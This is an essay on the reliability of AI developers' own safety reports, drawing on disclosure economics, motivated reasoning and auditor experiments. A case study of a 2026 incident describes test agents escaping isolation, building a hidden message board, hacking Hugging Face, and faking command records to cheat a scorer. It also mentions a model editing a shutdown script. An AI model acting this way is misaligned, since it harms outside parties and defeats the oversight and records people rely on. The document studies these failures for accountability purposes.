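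The table gives the results for 10,000 imaginary models, of which 2,000 have the hazard.

| What the builders do | Models reported "safe" | Hazardous models among them | Chance of hazard after a "safe" report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Report one test honestly | 7,400 | 200 | 2.7% |
| Run up to three tests and report any pass | 8,534 | 542 | 6.4% |
| Explain away half of all alarms | 8,700 | 1,100 | 12.6% |
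| Explain away all alarms | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

If the director knows that the builders explain away half of all alarms, she can work out the 12.6% herself and won't be fooled on average. But she still can't tell which "safe" reports to believe, because they all look the same. Of the 8,700 models in that row, 7,400 passed the test and have a 2.7% chance of being hazardous. The other 1,300 set off an alarm that the builders explained away, and they have a 69% chance of being hazardous.

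This loss of information leads to worse decisions however sceptical the director is. If she accepts a risk of up to 5%, honest reports would let her approve the 7,400 models that passed. With the biased reports she has to reject all 10,000, including 7,200 harmless ones that passed a sound test. If she accepts a risk of up to 15%, the biased reports lead her to approve 8,700 models, including 1,100 hazardous ones, compared with 200 hazardous ones under honest reporting.

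If the team that runs up to three tests also said how many it ran, she would regain most of the information she has lost. A model that passes on its first test has a 2.7% chance of being hazardous. The chance is 20% if it passes on the second test after one alarm, and 69% if it passes on the third after two alarms. The 6.4% figure is an average of these three cases. Economists have studied when people in the builders' position would choose to disclose such information.

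### When silence counts as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can keep quiet about it, but can't lie, because the buyer will eventually open the box. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". A seller who gives no number must have an empty box. Sellers therefore gain nothing by hiding the number, so they disclose it even if no law requires it.

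Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result by considering a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is as bad as it could be, so the salesman's best strategy is to reveal everything that matters.

This result is encouraging for the secret project. Suppose the director knows the builders have a hacking score and can verify any score they give her. If they leave it out, she assumes the worst possible score. A team with a mediocre score will report it to avoid looking terrible, so she gets the truth even from builders who would prefer to hide it.

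Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact presented. A director with a two-page summary is in much the same position. If she sees three good results and knows that the builders ran twenty tests, she should assume that the other seventeen results were no better than the worst of the three. She can't make that correction if she doesn't know how many tests they ran.

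Extreme scepticism can also be hard to maintain. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that a project called AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating, partly because the company had disclosed so little, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the project less credible. Assuming the worst gives developers a reason to disclose, but the rating may be wrong, and insiders can easily dismiss the reviewer as ignorant. In a secret project, the director would have to block a launch over a missing result while the builders told her, perhaps correctly, that the model was fine.

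### When nobody else knows which tests exist

Milgrom pointed out that his main result depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how much data the salesman has, but didn't do it himself.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied the closely related problem of why company managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't harm the business. One of his answers is that investors don't know whether a manager has the information at all, so they can't assume the worst whenever a manager is silent. Managers with bad news can therefore hide among those who have no information.

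A simple version of this argument shows how much can stay hidden. Suppose that a safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, with higher scores being safer. The builders have run the test with probability q, and if they haven't, they can't prove it. The director's estimate after silence combines two groups. Teams with no result have an expected score of 50, while teams that are hiding a result have a low one. Builders will disclose only scores above that combined estimate, which gives the cutoff:

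c = 100 × [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] / q

If the director thinks there is an even chance that the builders ran the test, they hide every score below about 41. If she is 90% sure that they ran it, they hide scores below 24, and if she is 99% sure, below about 9. The cutoff falls to zero only when she is certain, as in Grossman's example. At every level of doubt, the builders hide the worst scores, which matter most for a safety decision. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that full disclosure fails when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows.

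Need-to-know rules can easily leave a director unsure what a safety report omits. She may receive the finished report without the list of tests, the abandoned runs or the name of anyone who could supply them. If the builders don't mention a test of whether the model resists being shut down, she can't tell whether they skipped it for lack of time or ran it and disliked the result. A log that records every test as it starts would show her which happened, provided that the builders couldn't edit it and she knew it was complete.

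### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom both assume that sellers can't lie. But if only the builders can run the model, they could report a score of 12% when the real score was 40%, and nobody else could repeat the test. Economists call unverifiable statements that cost nothing to make "cheap talk".

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can convey some information when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. The speaker can credibly report only a range that contains the truth. Under the paper's further assumptions, the listener does better as their preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but the theorem still holds.

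Suppose again that the true safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The builders want the director to believe it is 10 points higher than it is, and they dislike her estimate being above or below that target. If she believed exact numbers, a team with a score of 40 would claim 50, so she can't rely on them. The most informative arrangement has just two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", which lead her to estimate 15 and 65. A team with a score of exactly 30 would like her to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates. Teams with lower scores prefer the first message and those with higher scores prefer the second, so neither group has a reason to lie.

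A modest bias therefore reduces a 100-point scale to two categories. If the builders want her estimate to be at least 25 points too high, she learns nothing from their messages. Similarly, she learns nothing from builders who want approval whatever the score, because they would send whichever message secured it.

Real builders usually find lying harder than this, perhaps because they are honest or afraid of being caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as opposite ends of a range, and most safety reports probably lie somewhere between them. A second team with access could make some claims easier to verify by rerunning the hacking test, comparing the weights with the logged fingerprint and counting the excluded runs. The builders would have to consider that any of these claims might be checked, even if the second team checked only a few.

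Other claims would remain impossible to verify. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't verify because "best" isn't defined. "The remaining risk is acceptable" has the same problem, even for someone with complete access to the model. How much the director can learn from such a statement depends on how closely her interests match the builders'. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a speaker can reveal everything to a listener with identical interests, but that unverifiable statements convey no information when their interests are directly opposed. A director who wants the launch as much as the builders do may therefore hear the whole truth from them, but she will be just as willing as they are to accept the risk.

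## Motivated reasoning under deadlines and rivalry

The sellers in the economists' models know how many apples are in the box and only decide what to say about them. Builders may not know their own system that well. If a deadline changes how they interpret their test results, they can give the director a wrong answer they believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence more leniently when it favours the conclusion one wants, often without noticing.

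### How people reach the conclusion they want

People are often said to ask "may I believe this?" about a welcome conclusion and "must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the experiments of the time and gave a more detailed account. In her view, people who want a particular answer still try to be rational, and accept it only if they find a justification that would convince a neutral observer. But their search is biased, because they mostly recall facts and rules that support the answer, and don't notice that other things they know could support the opposite one.

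In one of her own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as minor. In a later experiment, readers with a personal reason to reject a caffeine study could still tell its stronger points from its weaker ones, but overall they rated its methods as less sound than other readers did.

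Another experiment in the review gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one that it didn't. Both groups criticised the study they disliked for faults such as a small sample or missing controls, and they ended up further apart than they had started. But the researchers had supplied those criticisms, and before seeing them, even participants who disliked a study's conclusion had shifted their views towards it. Builders rarely lack such criticisms, because almost any test of a frontier model has real faults.

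Kunda acknowledged that many of these results could be explained another way. Heavy coffee drinkers may already have had different beliefs about coffee, although the men's answers count against that. She thought the evidence for motivated reasoning was strong, but called the case for her proposed mechanism "by no means ironclad".

### An ambiguous result in launch week

Suppose that on the Monday before a Friday launch, a tester runs the model 50 times on long office tasks and tells it that a script will shut it down. In four runs, the model edits the script. It may have been resisting shutdown, or it may have mistaken the script for one of the broken files it was supposed to repair.

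An engineer who needs to launch on Friday wonders whether the instructions were unclear, and finds that they were. She remembers two earlier alarms caused by unclear instructions, but not a third that turned out to be real. She rewrites the instructions, runs the test 50 more times and sees one edit. The team records the first batch as a faulty test and the remaining edit as noise.

A neutral observer might accept each of these steps, but a gap at least as large as four against one would appear in more than a third of such comparisons even if the new instructions made no difference. If the first batch had contained no edits, nobody would have spent Tuesday checking whether the instructions revealed that it was a test. The engineer acted in good faith, but she explained away an alarm, the same practice that made the "safe" reports in the earlier Bayesian example so uninformative.

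The deadline also affects how much evidence seems sufficient. Kunda describes an experiment in which people decided how many sports contests they needed to watch before predicting the season's rankings. Only those who expected each contest to take a lot of effort applied the rule that several contests predict better than one. She suggests that the rule was convenient, because if predictions improve quickly with each contest, a few will be enough. The experiment couldn't rule out that these people simply thought harder about the problem.

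Other researchers found that time pressure worsened ordinary errors, such as giving too much weight to first impressions. This suggests that a hurried team would also make more errors of this kind. It doesn't show that haste makes people more partisan, because the errors didn't favour a conclusion that anyone wanted.

Telling readers of the death-penalty studies to be objective did not reduce their bias, but asking them how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result eliminated it. People also reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgments to others, provided they learned this before seeing the evidence. If a director announces an outside review after the builders have read their results, it may therefore be too late to change how they interpret those results.

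### Experiments that assign people a side

When experimenters assign sides at random, people's earlier beliefs don't determine which side they take. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews several such experiments, in which people negotiated a legal dispute as either the plaintiff or the defendant. Both sides had the same facts, but each tended to think that a fair settlement was one that favoured it. This made them less likely to settle. The bias came from how people evaluated the information, and correcting it reduced the number of failed negotiations. A field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania found self-serving judgments of fairness in real negotiations too.

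Evaluators, unlike plaintiffs and defendants, have to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Nine later withdrew their answers. The auditors assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, and years of experience made no difference.

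This gap appeared even though the client was imaginary and the auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form's title included "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors hired by the company also valued it more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

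The second experiment tested whether people believed their own biased statements. Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller, the buyer's adviser and the seller's adviser. Everyone read the same file about a fictional company. After advising their clients, the advisers valued the company again in a private report that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million estimate by a panel of eight professors.

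The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. This gap suggests that they had not merely been telling their clients what they wanted to hear, since they had every reason to stop doing so at that point. Both groups knew that their role had influenced them, but thought it had moved their estimates by less than $1 million on average.

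The main result held when the same researchers repeated the experiment with another 112 people. The private averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. This time 57% of the advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' estimate, but only 25% were. A builder's confidence in a safety judgment may be a similarly poor guide to its accuracy.

Neither tying an adviser's pay to the client's result nor letting adviser and client get to know each other significantly changed the advisers' private estimates, though the researchers had predicted that both would increase bias. Each experiment split only 56 advisers among six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But advisers on a fixed fee were still biased, which suggests that changing who pays an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor working inside the developer) won't be enough to prevent bias if the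 evaluator still feels responsible to the builders.

### When the director knows about the conflict

If builders can't see their own bias, a director who knows about their conflict of interest might try to correct for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount a biased adviser's advice too little, even when they know about the conflict. Disclosure can also make the advice worse. Some advisers feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and some exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examined both motives in further experiments.

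The experimental results are mixed. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that some researchers think feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the reply is relevant to builders, whose bias may not involve any lying.

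In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy describe an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins. The advisers had a reason to exaggerate the value of one jar, but they also had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The director of a secret project usually has no competing team to consult, and may not learn for years whether the builders' advice was good.

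### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a regulator changes auditors' incentives over several years, which laboratory experiments can't show. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports.

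Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of most factories would have cost the auditor more than that, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half in each region, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
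- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings during unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would pass but look less suspicious than a perfect score might. The new arrangement cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

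Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). The dirtiest factories cut pollution the most, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and could now expect honest reports.

Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

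Every factory in the treatment group got all four changes, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. A project that copied only the central pay would have no basis for expecting an 80% improvement. Duflo and colleagues do have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The Gujarat result looks more encouraging than the private valuations, which stayed biased even when accuracy was rewarded. One likely reason is that many of the auditors knew their readings were false and could simply stop reporting them. A pollution reading also leaves less room for interpretation than a company's value, and a second measurement can contradict it.

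Safety tests require both measurement and interpretation. A score on a set of hacking tasks is a measurement, like a pollution reading. Deciding whether a model edited a shutdown script to resist shutdown or because of a misunderstanding requires interpretation, which is more like valuing a company.

### What a rival adds

Builders may also take risks that they have judged correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race to build a powerful AI in which every team knows exactly how much danger it is accepting.

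The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so skimping on safety makes a team faster. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − h, where h is the hostility between teams. If h is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

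Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth sh. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ / (hn)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. They take more risks when more teams compete, when they are more hostile to each other, or when skill matters less compared with cutting corners (a lower μ).

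Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can draw level by choosing s − Δ. Winning would be worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − h). The second team gains nothing by overtaking when these are equal, so the leader chooses s = Δ/h, or full safety if its lead is larger than h. With a lead of 0.3 over a bitter rival (h = 1), the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

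The table applies the paper's formulas to three invented races, including the case where each team knows only its own capability.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two bitter rivals, skill matters a lot (h = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five bitter rivals, skill matters a lot (h = 1, μ = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two milder rivals, skill matters little (h = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

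Disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who sees a rival close behind. Learning about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous, but in the last row, where hostility is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability take fewer risks on average than teams that know only their own.

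These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because the model isn't based on data. It does give a reason to keep capabilities secret from rivals. But if rivals learn them by spying, as Kokotajlo expects, the project would be in the fully informed race anyway and would still have no outside check on its own work. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which could reduce hostility. The argument for secrecy also concerns what rival teams know about capabilities, so it doesn't justify denying a cleared second team access to the AI system.

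Motivated reasoning would add to the danger in the model. A team willing to accept a 10% risk would run a 20% risk if its estimate were half the true figure. Rivalry makes that error more likely, because a team that fears losing wants to believe its system is ready.

### Builders who share the danger

The builders could reasonably object that they know the system better than any reviewer and have no reason to fool themselves about a disaster that could kill them too.

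In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams share the danger of a disaster, which would wipe out everything the winner hoped to gain. They still cut safety because they also dislike losing. A builder who thinks a rival's system would be worse may even consider a risky launch the responsible choice.

Shared danger can still improve judgment. Kunda found good evidence that people think more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences and they have no preferred answer. People also pay closer attention to arguments about policies that would affect them personally, and strong arguments can persuade them of things they didn't want to believe. An engineer who watches the model copy its weights to an outside server would find it hard to explain this away as harmless, and would have good reason to stop it.

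Weaker evidence leaves more room for bias, and danger can then increase the bias by making the truth more unpleasant. In the caffeine experiment, the women with the most to lose were the ones who doubted the warning. Kunda also mentions people who play down the early symptoms of skin cancer, even though they are the ones in danger and may "literally pay with their lives".

Timing also matters because missing Friday's launch would certainly hurt the builders this week, while a disaster might happen in a year or never. Moore and colleagues make a similar point about auditors, who know their clients personally but face only a remote chance of prosecution. Builders also don't share every danger. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital's network, the victims will probably be strangers to them.

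The builders' knowledge is a stronger point in their favour, because they may recognise that a test is faulty when an outsider would conclude that the model is dangerous. But expertise also makes it easier to come up with a convincing excuse. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies the subject, explains that the bias affects careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to it. A second team could ask the builders to explain an alarm and then test their explanation, but not let them decide whether the alarm counts.

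### From auditors and students to cleared researchers

Cleared AI researchers could be more or less biased than the people in these experiments. The advisers worked briefly for strangers with a few dollars at stake, while a builder may have spent years on the model and have a career that depends on it. This would probably strengthen the bias, although the failed predictions about pay and personal ties make that less certain. But builders also see many of their predictions fail in testing, and some may have joined the project because they worry about the technology, which could weaken the bias.

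The comparison with the Gujarat auditors is also imperfect because their false readings often look like ordinary fraud, and because the auditors depended on factories that could hire someone else. A government researcher may have no client to lose, though a manager can still reassign her.

The finding most likely to apply to secret AI systems is that similar people give different answers depending on whom they work for. This effect appeared when researchers randomly assigned people to a side, and again when the same auditors worked under two arrangements in Gujarat. A security clearance, which is meant to show that someone can be trusted with secrets, doesn't remove it.

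The size of the effect is much less certain. The eight-point gap between the two groups of auditors came from cases designed to be ambiguous, so a director can't correct a safety report by subtracting eight points.

A project could try to measure the bias in its own staff. It could give them transcripts of ambiguous model behaviour, tell a random half that they are working for the builders and the rest that they are working for an independent reviewer, and compare how often each group reports a problem. With only a few dozen people on the access list, each person would have to judge many transcripts for the test to reliably detect a gap as small as the auditors'.

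## How well AI developers' own safety reports have held up

Experiments on auditors give reason to expect biased judgments from builders, but they don't measure how accurate AI developers' safety reports have been. Measuring that requires comparing a developer's account of its own model with what other people later found, and few cases allow a good comparison. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

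OpenAI gave its first account on 21 July and a much fuller one on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published the results of their own investigation.

### OpenAI's first account

OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI models that work through tasks on their own by running commands and reading the results. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Starting on 8 July, agents escaped the test environment and reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it.

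Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. It said the models had been trying to get the test's answers and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the activity.

The claim about the security team was true but easy to misread. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dated the discovery to 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were to blame when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

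The environment was designed to be "highly isolated", but agents in OpenAI's training runs had got around the limits on internet access by 26 May. An internal team noticed some of the forbidden access at about that time. The public learned this from OpenAI's August report.

The July post also called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later OpenAI corrected the post, saying the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. METR and Redwood could not test that claim, and their agreement with OpenAI kept them from asking whether the prototype might have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data.

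OpenAI labelled its July findings preliminary, so these faults don't suggest an attempt to mislead. But on 21 July, only a day after it linked its agents to the attack, the company wrote that "all evidence" pointed to a single motive.

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood examined the incident. They worked from transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and from messages the agents had left for each other on an improvised message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The original plan allowed two days, and OpenAI then invited them back twice.

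| Visit in 2026 | Records available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day | A partial draft, with no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and all the messages | Roughly when agents acted, and that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
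| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and all the messages | How the agents coordinated, and that some had falsified parts of their own records |

The investigators estimated how much was missing by picking messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, they found the transcript for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

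OpenAI had assembled those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample will contain plenty of hacking but may leave out the earlier activity that explains why the agents did it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the investigators traced 93 out of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and matched another six to a likely author. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages that can be matched to an action or a likely author could still be as low as about 95%.

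The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI at first preferred to go ahead with the data they already had, because assembling more would take too long. It changed course after its own check confirmed how much was missing. If the work had ended after the planned two days, a published report would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would have left out the falsified records.

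About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research prototype. The investigators couldn't inspect its internals or prompt it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had only records of what the prototype had done, so they couldn't, for example, give it a solvable task and see whether it still tried to break out.

### What the records showed

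OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but they built a message board on a server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents found the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's July post didn't mention that the agents had communicated. The company first disclosed this at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

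Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the assigned flaw. Within hours, agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its "flags", the pieces of data that prove an attack succeeded, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. But their reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

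The agents spent the following days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the scoring and alter the records of their own actions. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' transcripts.

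The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and nearly all the agents showed some interest in both. OpenAI's July explanation was therefore partly right, but it left out what was probably the main motive. The omission matters because an agent that learns to falsify records can spoil every test and investigation that relies on them, which is more damaging than stealing the answers to one test.

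In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had faked the recorded results of commands. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out better fakes. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

Someone who saw only the ExploitGym scores would have learned almost none of this. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting a flag it worked out from the formula, which would have overstated its skill at the assigned task. The scores would not have reflected the far more serious ability the agents showed at Hugging Face.

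The investigators also found in the records that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued. This contradicted a charitable suggestion by Fortune (2026) in July that the models may not have considered the work cheating. One agent refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

Other parts of OpenAI's account held up. The transcripts supported 13 July as the date when the agents lost access to Hugging Face, and the investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people (their faking was aimed at the scorer), which matched what OpenAI's researchers had told the investigators.

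The two August reports differ on at least one detail. OpenAI wrote that an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, while the investigators described two that worked. Both counts could be right, but nobody reconciled them before publication. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report in advance, and checking it was not part of their job.

### AI agents as readers of the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A five-million-token transcript has about 3.75 million words and would take a person about 250 hours to read, or more than six working weeks.

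The investigators handed most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from the company. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages, and some of their errors went unnoticed for a long time. One agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one episode, an attacking agent disguised a malicious code change as routine diagnostics, and the analysis agent's write-up didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that the analysis agents had deliberately lied, but it wasn't confident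 that it would have caught them if they had.

The automated searches also missed faked commands. An early search for deception found none of them, and a later search designed to find them still missed some by the agent that had started the message board. So the report's claims about what agents did, which can be backed by quoted transcripts, are more reliable than its claims about what they didn't do, such as seriously trying to deceive people.

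The investigators think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, some readers on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI safety, asked whether the investigators could have used other companies' models. A model with no part in the attack would probably have made different mistakes, and comparing the two sets of answers would have shown where to look more closely.

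### The terms of the investigation

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about which models were involved, what they had been told and how they behaved. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

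OpenAI itself requested one of the seven questions, which was whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators concluded that it had, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it is also convenient for OpenAI because it shifts some of the blame from the model to the test.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut details of how it had trained the main model. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, these cuts removed nothing important to the conclusions. This partly solves the problem of not knowing what an omission means. Readers can't see what was removed, but they know that the people who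 saw it didn't think it would change the findings.

The investigators disclosed a secondary interest of their own. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

One LessWrong commenter wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the first data proved inadequate. The criticism fits the choice of questions better than the answers. The investigators took no fee, published the terms, and told OpenAI in each of their first two drafts that its data was incomplete.

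### Warnings that OpenAI reported itself

OpenAI itself reported the facts that reflect worst on its oversight. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

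The volume of agent activity crashed the server on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs. OpenAI put it more gently, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It added that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware in early July of the message board or its significance. So some staff had seen the behaviour, linked it to the right test and identified the message board, but the people above them did not have all of this information.

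The responders acted much like the engineer in the earlier example who blames a misconfigured firewall. They were right to fix a real software flaw, but the flaw didn't explain why the agents had gone looking for one. Nothing in the sequence of events shows that a deadline influenced anyone. People running a hacking test may simply have expected the agents to hack things.

The outside investigation couldn't have uncovered most of this history. It excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server with a clean one. OpenAI assured them that they weren't missing any critical steps from the ten days before that. The self-assessment was therefore more informative about the missed warnings than the outside investigation was. Readers have good reason to believe a company that admits to overlooking alarms,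 but the admission doesn't show whether the company overlooked others.

### Outside reviews in ordinary times

Most outside checks of developers' safety claims examine documents or test a model that is about to be released, rather than following an incident. They can still expose claims that nobody outside the developer can verify.

METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight gpt-oss models for dangerous capabilities. METR recommended clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as high-risk. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical danger, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. OpenAI's statement may well be true, but preregistration is meant to let outsiders check that a threshold wasn't chosen after the results came in, and they can't check an unpublished one. METR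 counted the recommendation on criteria as partly met and five other urgent ones as fully met.

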